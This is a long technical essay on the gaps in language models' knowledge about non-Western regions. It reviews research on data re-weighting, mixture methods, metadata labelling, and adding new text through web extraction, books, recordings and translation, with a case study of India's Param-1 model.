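A 2022 forecast by Kandpal and colleagues now looks too pessimistic. They extrapolated from models trained on one fixed collection of text that models might need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents. The largest models of that time trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, whereas recent frontier models train on tens of trillions, which gives them many more chances to learn an uncommon fact. That would help explain why Gemini 3 Pro stores nearly all the facts that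 Calderon and colleagues took from little-visited Wikipedia pages.

### What later training does to a fact

After pretraining, developers train a model on example instructions and answers, then on preferences between answers, and increasingly on worked solutions that teach it to reason. Sahu and colleagues labelled 5.6 million items from popular public datasets for each stage and from several others for comparison. Cultural content appeared in 65% of the pretraining documents, 12% of the instruction data, 18% of the preference data and under 1% of the reasoning data.

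The overall share of cultural content rises between the instruction and preference data, although the paper describes a consistent decline. The rise is due to the mix of subjects, as mathematics makes up 42% of the instruction data but only 4% of the preference data. Within most subjects, the share falls. In the humanities and arts, for instance, it drops from 49% to 36%.

The drop from 65% is also hard to interpret. The researchers labelled whole documents for pretraining but only the user's prompts for the later stages, and a long web page is more likely to mention something cultural than a short question. They also sampled 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each other language, so 65% isn't the share in CulturaX as a developer would normally use it.

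The labels are uncertain. Three people labelled a subset in each of seven language varieties, and their agreement on cultural content ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The model's agreement with the majority of them ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. Agreement on location was much higher in nearly every case, so the table of countries is more reliable than the cultural percentages.

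Cultural content also differs from factual knowledge. The labelling instructions classed an arithmetic problem about the cost of a wedding in India as cultural, but not a request for information about Mount Everest. A dataset could lose most of its cultural content by this measure and still keep many facts about Nepal.

Still, later training probably gives models little practice in answering questions about local life, which could make them worse at using what they learned in pretraining. They may also forget some of it, but Sahu and colleagues say they don't know how much cultural knowledge later training erases.

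The evidence that later training can hide facts is better. Li found that refusals can lower a heavily safety-trained model's score by tens of percentage points on questions it could otherwise answer. Badhe and colleagues describe a similar effect of training on human preferences, where a model learns to hedge on obscure topics because it is penalized more for a wrong answer than for a vague one. Hedging is useful when the model would have been wrong, but it also withholds answers that would have been right.

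A fact can also be lost while the model generates its answer. Many systems choose each token at random from the more likely candidates and exclude the rest, and Badhe and colleagues warn that the right token for a rare fact is often among those excluded. This exclusion probably causes few errors by itself, since a model that gives the right answer such a low probability would rarely produce it anyway.

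### Is the knowledge missing or unused?

Researchers disagree about which of these losses matters most today. In a paper subtitled "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data", Sahu and colleagues argue that too much work on culture assumes models already have the knowledge and only need the right prompt. But their audit measures how much text there is and doesn't test whether a model has learned any particular fact. It also finds the most cultural content in pretraining, when models acquire most of their knowledge. Fine-tuning a small model on the culturally labelled data did little for its cultural scores, which is a problem for this remedy but doesn't settle the dispute.

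The evidence that knowledge is missing is stronger for small models. When Calderon and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 family on facts from Wikipedia, the version with 1 billion parameters had failed to store 85% of them, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. This matters for regional projects, which often start from small models because they are cheap to train. The model built in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, for example, has 1.1 billion parameters. Prompting alone is unlikely to draw many obscure facts from a model of that size.

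For the strongest models, which had stored nearly all the facts, the Wikipedia results suggest the opposite. Reasoning helped these models most where their recall was worst. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's gap in recall between popular and little-visited pages from 21 points to 12.5. This does not seem to have been mere guesswork, because reasoning recovered only 5 to 20% of the facts that models hadn't stored, a far lower rate than for stored facts. However, Calderon and colleagues divided the facts by page views, not by region, so the results give no figure for Africa.

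Prompts that name a culture provide more evidence that models have knowledge they don't use. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models performed considerably better when prompts stated the cultural context than when the models had to infer it. Mentioning Malawi in a prompt, for example, can't reliably get a model to give the country's malaria guideline unless the model has learned it. Some of the gain may come from removing ambiguity, though, since the right drug to try first differs between countries. Naming the culture also made the models' open-ended writing more uniform and stereotyped.

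The broadest evidence for unused knowledge comes from *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026), which tested about 80 models in 13 languages. It examined whether models access local knowledge better in the local language, even when their weaker command of that language hides this advantage. To test this, the researchers asked multiple-choice questions about local culture and culturally neutral ones, each in both English and the local language.

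They first estimated a difficulty *b* for each question and an ability *θ* for each model on each kind of question in each language. The probability of a right answer is then 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *θ*)). Next, they calculated how much a model's ability changed when it switched from English to the local language:

- *N* is the change on neutral questions, which should reflect its command of the language.
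- *C* is the change on cultural questions, which should reflect both its command of the language and its access to local knowledge.
- *C* − *N* is therefore the advantage of the local language for reaching local knowledge.

In Telugu and Nepali, for example, *N* averaged −1.22 and *C* averaged −0.27. Models did worse in the local language on both kinds of question, but by much less on the cultural ones, giving an advantage of 0.95. The advantage was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that weak scores in local languages come largely from poor command of the language rather than missing cultural knowledge.

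Translation could also produce some of this pattern. The neutral questions came from *Global MMLU* and were translated from English into the local language, while the researchers translated the cultural questions from the local language into English. If translation makes questions slightly harder, *N* will be too low and *C* too high, and both errors increase the apparent advantage. Native speakers removed poor translations of the cultural questions, which should limit the problem but may not eliminate it. Even a real advantage only shows that a model does better in one language than another, since it could know more about Nepal in Nepali than in English and still know very little about it.

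Much of the disagreement probably comes from testing different facts, as with the conflict between the Wikipedia study and *NaijaFacts*, but here the studies also test different models. A small model may lack a fact that a stronger one has stored but fails to recall. Facts that appear in only one wording may fall between these two cases, because a model can memorise the sentence and still be unable to answer a question about it. New documents that restate such a fact in different words could help even though the model has already stored it.

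A direct test would need a model whose training text is public. Researchers could search that text for matched facts about Britain and Malawi, then apply the storage and recall tests that Calderon and colleagues used. This could show whether the fact behind each wrong answer was absent from the text, rare in it, or stored but not recalled, and how much of the model's deficit on Malawi each cause explained.

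## Re-weighting and labelling the text a model already has

Re-weighting changes how often training uses existing text, or how much that text counts, without adding new text. A developer who wants a model to learn more from its Swahili documents can sample each one twice as often, or make each one count double when training adjusts the model's weights. Either is far cheaper than collecting new documents. It is hard to choose how much to re-weight, because text in small languages runs out quickly and training then has to repeat it many times.

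A developer can also label existing text, for example by putting the web address and country before each news article, so the model can learn where the text comes from.

### Sampling small languages more often

If a developer samples all the text at random, each language's share of training matches its share of the collection. Suppose the collection has 1,000 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Swahili, and the developer has enough compute to train on 1,000 billion. Swahili then makes up 0.1% of training, and the model goes through the Swahili text about once.

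Temperature sampling makes the shares less unequal. If language *i* has *n*ᵢ tokens, its share of training is

*p*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ^*a* / Σⱼ *n*ⱼ^*a*

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1. (The temperature is 1/*a*.) Setting *a* to 1 leaves the original proportions alone, and setting it to 0 gives every language the same share. With *a* = 0.7 and sizes in billions, English counts as 1,000^0.7, or 126, and Swahili as 1. Swahili's share is therefore 1/127, or 0.8%, which comes to about 8 billion tokens of training from only 1 billion tokens of text.

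| *a* | English share | Swahili share | Passes over the Swahili text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.3 | 88.8% | 11.2% | 112 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 500 |

Developers have used both middle settings. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) lists an *a* of about 0.7 for the multilingual model mBERT and 0.3 for its successors XLM-R and mT5. With a budget of a trillion tokens on mC4, a large web collection, the lower value means more than 100 passes over the text in the smallest languages.

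A single number, *a*, sets the balance between all the languages. In mC4, English has 70 times as much text as Chinese and 92,000 times as much as Yorùbá, so a value of *a* that gives Chinese a reasonable share will make the model train on the same Yorùbá text an enormous number of times.

### Why repeated text stops helping

The first few times a model trains on a passage, it learns patterns that also help it predict other text. Once it predicts the passage well, most of its remaining errors come from details specific to that passage. Learning those details helps little with new text and can make predictions on it worse, which is called overfitting. Researchers detect overfitting by measuring loss, the average of −log p that training minimises, on text the model never trained on.

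Repeating training text a few times does little harm to a model's performance. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure the effect of repetition. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its held-out loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

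They summarised their results in a formula for how much new text a repeated collection is worth:

*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))

*U* is the number of different tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *R*\* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. By this formula, four passes over the billion tokens of Swahili are worth 3.7 billion new tokens, and eight passes are worth 6.6 billion. But 112 passes are worth only 16 billion, which is almost the maximum from any number of passes. Going from *a* = 0.7 (eight passes) to *a* = 0.3 (112 passes) therefore means 14 times as much training on Swahili for less than two and a half times the benefit.

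Even that is probably too generous, because the formula assumes that extra passes never do harm. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that repeated passes over 200 million tokens first lowered and then raised the held-out loss of a model with 300 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen such runs too, but left most of them out when fitting their formula.

The safe number of passes depends on the size of the model. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. When they trained models on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. Going over one chunk of text repeatedly before moving to the next gave worse results than spreading the repeats out.

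Stronger weight decay, a standard technique that pulls a model's weights towards zero during training, can reduce the damage from repeating text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that it cut overfitting by about 70%. Small languages are still at a disadvantage. They need repetition most, but *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) found that the number of useful passes grows with the size of the collection.

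These experiments mostly measured how well models predict new text, not how well they recall facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's models kept storing more beyond 100 exposures to each fact, so a hundred passes over a Swahili newspaper might keep strengthening a model's memory of the articles even after its predictions of other Swahili text start to get worse. But every pass repeats the same wording, so the model may still be unable to answer questions about what it has memorised.

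### Limiting the number of passes

Chung and colleagues designed UniMax to divide training as evenly as possible among languages without exceeding a fixed number of passes over any language's text. The developer sets a token budget and a limit on passes, then works through the languages from the one with the least text to the one with the most. Each language gets an equal share of the remaining budget, unless that share would exceed the limit. In that case, it gets only as many tokens as the limit allows, and the rest of its share stays in the budget for the remaining languages.

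For example, a model might have a training budget of 300 billion tokens, a limit of four passes over any text, and collections of 1 billion tokens in Swahili, 100 billion in Portuguese and 1,000 billion in English. An equal split would give each language 100 billion tokens, but that would require 100 passes over the Swahili text, so Swahili gets 4 billion. Portuguese and English each get half of the remaining 296 billion. That 148 billion is about one and a half passes over the Portuguese text, but only about 15% of the English text.

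In tests of models with up to 13 billion parameters, UniMax did slightly better than temperature sampling. On TyDi QA, a set of questions that native speakers wrote in nine languages, a model trained for longer than the others scored 83.1 with UniMax, 82.8 with *a* = 0.3 and 81.2 with no adjustment. The larger models overfitted badly to Yorùbá at *a* = 0.3 but not with UniMax.

English made up 47.7% of the training data without adjustment and about 1% with UniMax, yet the model trained without adjustment scored only 1% better in English. However, this version of TyDi QA supplies a passage containing the answer, so it tests reading more than recall, and a model could forget many facts about America without the loss showing in its score.

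Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used UniMax in *AfriqueLLM* to prepare text in 20 African languages and four others for continued pretraining. Their token counts show how UniMax affects languages with different amounts of text.

| Language | Tokens available | Tokens used in training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 5.30 billion | 1.07 billion | 0.2 |
| Swahili | 2.92 billion | 1.07 billion | 0.4 |
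| Hausa | 500 million | 1.07 billion | 2.1 |
| Yorùbá | 258 million | 1.03 billion | 4 |
| Tswana | 92 million | 368 million | 4 |

The model is trained on the Tswana text four times instead of once, but the repetition adds no new facts. Swahili loses 63% of its text. A fact about Tanzania that appears in ten of the Swahili documents will appear in about four of those used, and a fact that appears in only one will probably be lost. UniMax therefore gives languages more equal shares of the training text, but it can remove rare facts from a middle-sized language. A developer who cared mainly about knowledge of East Africa would do better to keep all the Swahili.

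### Letting the model's own errors set the weights

Neither temperature sampling nor UniMax takes account of what the model is finding hard. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, does. Ordinary training minimises average loss, so a language with 0.1% of the text has almost no influence on the result. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over *θ* of max over *g* of *L*_g(*θ*)

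where *θ* stands for the model's weights and *L*_g is its average loss on group *g*. *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) used pairs of languages as the groups, and *CTC-DRO* (2025) applied the idea to speech recognition. In practice, training alternates between two steps. It raises the importance of groups with high loss, then adjusts the model with those groups counting for more.

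A high loss doesn't always mean that the model has much left to learn, though. Nobody can predict the next digit in a list of telephone numbers, so plain group DRO would waste training on such lists. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, dealt with this by comparing the model with another one:

1. Train a small reference model on the text in its ordinary proportions.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, and measure its excess loss on each group, which is roughly how much worse it does than the reference model. Multiply each group's weight by e^(excess loss), rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and repeat throughout training.
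3. Average the weights over the whole run, and use them as the sampling shares for a full-sized model.

Suppose English and Swahili start with equal weights. The proxy's loss on English is 2.5 against the reference model's 2.4, and on Swahili it is 3.6 against 3.0. The excess losses are 0.1 and 0.6, so the weights are multiplied by 1.11 and 1.82. After rescaling, Swahili has 62% of the weight.

Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose how much weight to give each source of text when training a model with 8 billion. This added 8% to the computation needed for training. On the Pile, a mostly English collection of 22 sources, the new weights raised the large model's average accuracy on five tests by 6.5 percentage points over the default weights. The model also matched the final accuracy of the one trained with default weights in 2.6 times fewer steps.

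Those five tests included trivia questions, so the method can improve recall of some facts. But it did so by raising the share of general web text from 11% to 61%, while cutting the share of medical papers in PubMed Central from 10.7% to 0.5%. This makes rare facts in those papers even rarer in the training data. The weights were also unstable, since a proxy model with a billion parameters favoured a different source.

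Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, later compared DoReMi and several rivals with a simple even mix of sources, and none of the existing methods beat the even mix every time. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens, so lower is better. DoReMi beat the even mix on three of six combinations of sources, but on web text, code and Wikipedia together, its perplexity was 6.9 points higher.

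This experiment differed from the original because its models had only 160 million parameters and Xie and colleagues had compared DoReMi with the Pile's default proportions. Still, Chen and colleagues' explanation is convincing. DoReMi sets each group's weight from that group's own loss and ignores how much training on one group helps with another. That would be a serious omission for languages, since Spanish text can help a model learn Portuguese. But an even mix is impractical when groups differ in size as much as English and Swahili. In the earlier example, it would require 500 passes over the Swahili text.

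Repetition also causes problems for methods that choose a mixture in a small trial, as Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) showed in *Repetition Mismatch*. Suppose a developer tests *a* = 0.3 with a sixteenth of the full budget. The trial model goes through the Swahili seven times and does well, but the final model would go through it 112 times. The paper's solution is to shrink the trial's Swahili collection to a sixteenth as well, so that both models make the same number of passes.

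Zhou and colleagues tested this by mixing a small set of good Wikipedia articles with web text, using a model with 1.17 billion parameters. The short trial's estimate of the best share of web text was off by 85 percentage points when they ignored repetition, and by 10 when they matched it to the full run. Matching made the estimate worse for their smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. They note that DoReMi and similar methods don't account for repetition.

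*GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025), a newer method, gives priority to the targets that are improving most slowly. It divides each target's latest fall in loss by its current loss, then favours training text that helps the targets with the lowest values. In one experiment, it chose a mixture of mainstream languages that made models better at predicting text in eight languages with little data. Training on such a mixture could improve a model's command of those eight languages, but the mixture won't contain facts written down only in one of them.

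### How much languages interfere with one another

Giving one language more of a fixed training budget leaves less for the others. Languages can also compete for a model's limited number of weights, a problem called the curse of multilinguality. But training on text in one language often improves a model's performance in another. Several recent studies have tried to measure the balance between these effects.

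The largest is *ATLAS*, for which Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They predict a model's loss on, say, Swahili with

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters and the other letters, apart from *D*, are fitted constants. *D* is the effective amount of Swahili text. It includes the Swahili itself, discounted for repetition, plus the text in every other language multiplied by a number that represents how much it helps with Swahili.

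In a separate comparison, they trained a model on two languages in equal parts and checked how much longer it took to match a model trained on one of them alone. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Sharing a script also helped. Pairs that shared one had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that didn't, where zero means no effect. Both averages are negative, so most of these pairs probably interfered with each other to some extent. Transfer can also cross language families, though an earlier scaling law assumed it couldn't. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) gives the example of Japanese, which helps a model with Chinese far more than Spanish does because Japanese and Chinese share so much vocabulary.

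Covering more languages requires a moderate increase in model size and training text. Longpre and colleagues estimate that going from 50 languages to 200 without losing quality in any of them takes a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 32% less text per language, because training on one language improves the model's performance in others.

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found even less interference. They kept English at 40% of the training data for a 3-billion-parameter model and raised the number of languages from 25 to 400. English loss was 2.678 with either number of languages. However, the added languages had so little text that including them in their natural proportions hardly changed the mixture. When the researchers used temperature sampling to give these languages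 more weight, English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, a small increase that fits the moderate interference *ATLAS* predicts.

They also separated the effect of adding English from the effect of removing other languages. With a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens, loss in the other languages was fairly stable until English passed about 40%, then rose. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, loss in those languages didn't rise even when English made up 60% of the total. English mainly does harm by displacing text in other languages, so a developer who can pay for a longer run doesn't have to choose between them.

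These findings all concern loss, and facts may not transfer between languages as easily as grammar or vocabulary. Training on English text may make a model much better at predicting Yorùbá without enabling it to state in Yorùbá the facts it learned in English, as with the British questions in *NaijaFacts*.

### Labelling text with its origin

Labels are meant to help a model keep facts about different places apart. "The president" could refer to different people in articles from Lagos and Washington. Without other clues, a model has to divide its probability between their names, but a Nigerian web address before the article shifts that probability toward the Nigerian president's name.

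In *Metadata Conditioned Large Language Models for Localization*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this by training 31 models from scratch on English-language news from 17 countries. The models had 0.5 billion or 1 billion parameters, and each trained on 41.9 billion tokens. They put each article's web address, country and continent before its text, and trained other models on the same news without these labels.

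Some of the models were trained on news from only one continent. The table gives the perplexity of the larger ones on new articles from that continent, not counting the labels. Europe means only the UK and Ireland, and America means the US, Canada and Jamaica.

| Continent | Without labels | With labels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10.49 | 9.06 | 14% |
| America | 8.98 | 8.35 | 7% |
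| Asia | 8.29 | 7.53 | 9% |
| Europe | 9.32 | 8.55 | 8% |

The benefit disappeared when the test articles had no labels. The labelled African model then had a perplexity of 10.39, barely better than the unlabelled model's 10.49, and the other three labelled models did slightly worse than the unlabelled ones. This suggests that labels mostly help a model apply what it has learned about a place, though the unfamiliar format of the test articles could also have hurt the labelled models.

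A single model trained on all four continents also improved with labels, and came close to the separate continental models. The web address alone worked at least as well as the address, country and continent together. This is convenient for developers, who usually have the address of every page they collect but may not know its country.

Labels could not make up for missing text. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models on news from three continents at a time and tested them on news from the fourth. Perplexity on the fourth continent's news rose whichever continent they left out, with or without labels.

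### Why lower perplexity is not the same as more knowledge

Perplexity is an average over every token in an article, and few of those tokens state a fact that anyone would ask about. A 500-token article about the fictional Chisomo District Hospital might give its opening year, 1974. If a model raises its probability for "1974" from 1% to 50%, it has practically learned the date, but that change alone lowers its perplexity on the article by only 0.8%. The 14% improvement for Africa could come entirely from tokens that don't state such facts.

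A web address helps with many of those because it identifies the newspaper, and so its spelling, stock phrases and usual subjects. Many newspapers also put words from the headline in the address, which would reveal part of the article's content. This could explain why the address works as well as the country and continent combined, but models may instead be inferring only the country from the address.

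Mukherjee and colleagues therefore tested factual knowledge more directly, with 800 multiple-choice questions about the 17 countries. Two versions of GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, and two people checked the answers. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the labelled model with a billion parameters got 71.1% right. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which is about the same size but was trained on far more text, got 71.7%. These scores cover only the 714 questions that every model answered in a valid form.

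Matching Llama with so little text is impressive, but the labels may not be the main reason for it. The questions concern facts likely to appear in news from the same years as the training articles, which favours any model trained on that news. The labelled model also did better than the unlabelled one, which is a fairer comparison. But the researchers chose the web addresses, countries and continents in the test prompts at random, so a question about Kenya could follow a label for Ireland. The test therefore can't show that a matching label helps a model recall a fact.

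Labels during training may still help models store facts. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that Allen-Zhu and Li found better memorisation with labels in their artificial biographies. Labels may help by marking which text is worth memorising. Testing this for real places would require asking both models the same questions about Kenya with a correct label, a wrong label and no label.

### Rare facts, absent facts and countries that write in English

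Re-weighting helps most with rare facts, such as the date of Chisomo's opening if it appears in only two training documents. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about 10 points with each tenfold increase in relevant documents. If a repeat helped as much as a new document, four passes would raise accuracy on such facts by about 6 points and 16 passes by about 12. The real gain is probably smaller, because every pass repeats the same wording. Re-weighting alone, within safe limits, is therefore unlikely to close a gap as wide as the one in *NaijaFacts*.

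If the date is absent from the training text, re-weighting that text can't help. Loss-based methods can't detect the gap either, because they only measure errors on text the developer already has.

Weighting by language can even make things worse for countries that publish in English, as Malawi's government and main newspapers do. Both documents about the hospital would count as English, along with text from Texas and London. In the UniMax example with a budget of 300 billion tokens, training used only 15% of the English text, so the chance that it would leave out both documents is about 73%. The model would meanwhile train on any Chichewa text several times, but that text might not mention the hospital's opening.

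Chung and colleagues themselves doubt that language is the right unit, and suggest giving each speaker equal importance instead. That would still group Malawian English with American English. Weighting by country would separate them. This is feasible for news, because the country can often be identified from the web address. For other text, a developer could use a language model to label the country, as Sahu and colleagues did for web documents. The developer could then give Malawi's English documents more weight without having to raise the share of English as a whole, although the limits on repetition would apply to them as they do to a small language.

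## Adding non-Western text: sources, translation and consent

Corpus enrichment means adding new text to a training collection. It can reinforce rare facts, as re-weighting does, but it can also add missing ones. It is slower and more expensive than re-weighting because someone has to find, record or write the text, and often get permission to use it.

A developer who promises to add Malawian text could mean text in a language of Malawi, text about Malawi or text by Malawians, and can add any one of these without the other two. American recipes translated into Chichewa are in a Malawian language but contain nothing about the country. A British charity's English reports on Malawian farming are about Malawi, but outsiders wrote them. A Malawian programmer's English answers to questions about Python are neither about Malawi nor in one of its languages.

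To close a knowledge deficit about a place, a developer mainly needs text about it, in any language. But it also matters who wrote the text. Peters and colleagues give the example of the phrase "Black women", which may appear more often in other people's descriptions than in Black women's own writing. A model told to answer as a Black woman would then draw mostly on what others say about Black women.

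### Getting more out of the web

The easiest new text to obtain is already in web archives, on pages that earlier datasets discarded or assigned to the wrong language. For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) extracted 5 billion documents in languages other than English from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, dating from 2013 to April 2024. They sorted the pages with a classifier that recognises 1,880 languages, over ten times as many as the classifier used for the English FineWeb. They then removed near-duplicates and set the quality filters separately for each language. A rule about average word length that suits English, for instance, would discard good German text, because German words are longer. In 11 of the 14 languages they tested, models trained on FineWeb2 did better than those trained on earlier multilingual datasets.

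Most of this text is in languages that already had a lot of it. Russian, Mandarin, German, Spanish and Japanese make up 52% of the documents, according to figures in *Apertus* (2025), a paper on an open multilingual model. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer.

The small collections are also narrow. In 70% of the combinations, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model can learn some grammar from a translation of Exodus, but little about the place where people speak the language.

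Some of the text is in the wrong language. When a small language closely resembles a large one, pages in the large one can make up more than 90% of what a classifier assigns to the small one. Penedo and colleagues therefore listed words that are common in each language and uncommon in others. In about a third of the languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of these words. The researchers discarded such documents unless the web address suggested that the label was right.

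Even widely spoken languages have a limited supply of web pages. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* describes ClassiCC-PT, a collection of about 125 billion tokens from just three web snapshots, roughly as much as other large public collections of Portuguese. FineWeb2 drew on 32 times as many snapshots but has only 1.6 times as many Portuguese documents. The comparison is rough, because FineWeb2 removed duplicates across all its snapshots and ClassiCC-PT only within each one. Still, it suggests that each further snapshot adds few new pages in Portuguese, the world's fifth most spoken language.

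In the example of Chisomo District Hospital, better extraction could recover the old newspaper notice of its opening if an earlier filter had discarded it, but not a ledger that nobody ever put online.

### Books, recordings and commissioned writing

To add the ledger, someone has to photograph it and convert the images into text, usually with optical character recognition (OCR). Books and archives are a promising source of missing facts because much of what they contain never reached the web. But OCR makes mistakes, which do the most harm when a fact has only one source. If the software misreads 1974 as 1971 and no other document gives the date, nothing in training will correct the error.

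Developers can also ask people to write new text. In *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024), native speakers wrote or corrected 204,000 pairs of questions and answers in 65 languages, or about 3,100 per language. The project took a year and involved 2,997 people from 110 countries, according to *Aya Model* (2024), a companion paper. Even if each pair averaged 1,000 tokens, the dataset would be less than 0.2% of the size of ClassiCC-PT.

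That makes it better suited to fine-tuning, its intended purpose, than to pretraining. Text written by native speakers also need not be about their country, since a native speaker can write an excellent question about photosynthesis. A small dataset could do much more to close a knowledge gap if its contributors concentrated on local facts that no website contains.

Speech recordings can include people who write little or nothing online. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes Project Vaani, a Google-funded effort to collect more than 150,000 hours of audio across every district of India. Google's local partners record people in the field, partly to capture dialects within each language.

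A model that processes only text needs transcripts of these recordings. At 150 words a minute, 150,000 hours would come to about 1.35 billion words, which is a small amount for pretraining. The recordings will probably be most useful for helping voice systems understand how people speak. Whether they also help a model learn about each district depends on what the speakers talk about.

Togo has invited its citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations for models in local languages, as Barker (2026) reported in *Africa’s AI challenge* in October.

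### What translation adds

Machine translation is a far cheaper way to produce text in a small language. *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, warns that the results may lack linguistic precision and cultural understanding. A Gates Foundation report that Pollard cites gives an example from Malawi. When a pregnant woman says her water has broken, a model might translate her words literally into English as "thrown away water". Training a model on thousands of such mistakes would teach it that they are normal usage.

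Even a perfect translation contains only the facts in the original, so translating English text adds few facts about regions that the text rarely covers. Suppose that one in every 10,000 tokens of an English collection comes from text about Malawi. If a developer translates a billion tokens of it into Chichewa and the length stays the same, only about 100,000 tokens of the translation will be about Malawi, and they will repeat facts already in the English text.

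The translated text is still useful. It trains a model in Chichewa and may let it produce facts in Chichewa that it could previously produce only in English. When Afolabi and colleagues asked about British facts in Yorùbá, accuracy dropped, and the size of the drop shows how much there is to gain. Translation also repeats rare facts in the training data, though repeating a fact in Chichewa may improve English answers less than a new English document would.

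Translating Chichewa text into English can improve English answers about Malawi more than translating English text into Chichewa. If Chichewa pages give a hospital's opening date and English pages don't, a translation adds that date to the English text, which makes up most of the training data.

Synthetic text, written by a language model, has a similar limit. A model that writes about Malawi from its weights alone can't state facts it never learned, and may invent some. Synthetic text is more useful when the developer gives the model a document to rewrite. For example, a model could turn each row of a statistical table into several sentences and questions. This would provide the varied wording that Allen-Zhu and Li found models need to use what they have memorised.

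### How much Hindi Param-1 added

India's government-backed BharatGen project tries to change the mix of training text from the start. It began at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay in September 2024 and has since produced several models, including the 2.9-billion-parameter Param-1. Communications of the ACM's *Aligning AI with Culture* reports that Param-1 covers 19 Indian language varieties and that 25% of its training data was in Indian languages, compared with about 0.01% for mainstream models, though both percentages need qualification.

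Hindi was the only Indian language in Param-1's training data, according to Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues (2025) in *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model*, the paper on its development. They too give a figure of 25%, but their token counts imply a higher share. In the first and longest phase of pretraining, 1.52 trillion of the 5 trillion tokens (30%) were Hindi. Two later phases used equal amounts of Hindi and English, which brought Hindi to 37% of the total.

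The 25% could be a share of words. A tokeniser from the same family as Param-1's uses about 1.77 tokens per Hindi word and 1.35 per English word. At those rates, Hindi would be about 25% of the words in the first phase.

The 0.01% figure seems out of date. Pundalik and colleagues attribute it to Meta's Llama models and cite *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), but Hindi is one of the eight languages that Llama 3 officially supports. The figure fits GPT-3, released in 2020, much better. Hindi made up 0.01% of GPT-3's training data according to *All Languages Matter* (2023), and 0.005% of its tokens according to *Beyond English* (2025). The figure also fits Llama 2. *MEXA* (2024) notes that Meta's published table for that model included languages above 0.005%, and Hindi does not seem to have been among them, according to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025).

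*UberWeb* (2026) estimates that Llama 3.2 was trained on about 100 billion tokens in each of seven languages, out of 9 trillion in total, or an average of 1.1% per language. Hindi's share may be well below the average, but 0.01% would be less than a billion tokens, which seems too little for a language Meta chose to support. Even the unadjusted web has a higher share of Hindi, since *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025) puts Hindi and five other major Indian languages at about 0.5% of Common Crawl. Hindi's share in Param-1 is therefore probably tens of times its share in Llama 3.2, rather than the 2,500 times that the two published figures imply.

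The amount of Hindi in Param-1's training data is also a poor guide to how much the model could learn about India. The Hindi text came from scanned books, cleaned web pages and translations. The books could supply facts missing from the web, but any text translated from English would mostly repeat facts already available in English.

To keep out code and mathematics, the team discarded documents dense with numbers, which may also have removed useful facts such as official statistics.

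After the first phase, Param-1 sometimes failed to recall facts, so Pundalik and colleagues added encyclopedias, textbooks and manuals in the second. They also included matching sentences in Hindi and English to help the model connect facts across the two languages. Even so, it scored 60% on an English-language test of Indian culture, about 10 points behind models of similar size from Google and Alibaba.

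BharatGen has since broadened its coverage with Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model that covers 22 Indian languages and English, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board*. In an earlier interview, *'No Single Tariff Can Hit Us'* (2026), its chief executive, Rishi Bal, said BharatGen had built more than 20 trillion tokens of data. Most of Param-1's training text was English, so this total presumably includes a lot of English too.

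BharatGen is part of a wider programme in which India's government had picked 20 home-grown models to support by July 2026, as ANI reported in *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). In Latin America, the Latam-GPT project aims to train a model only on data from the region.

### The coalition of September 2026

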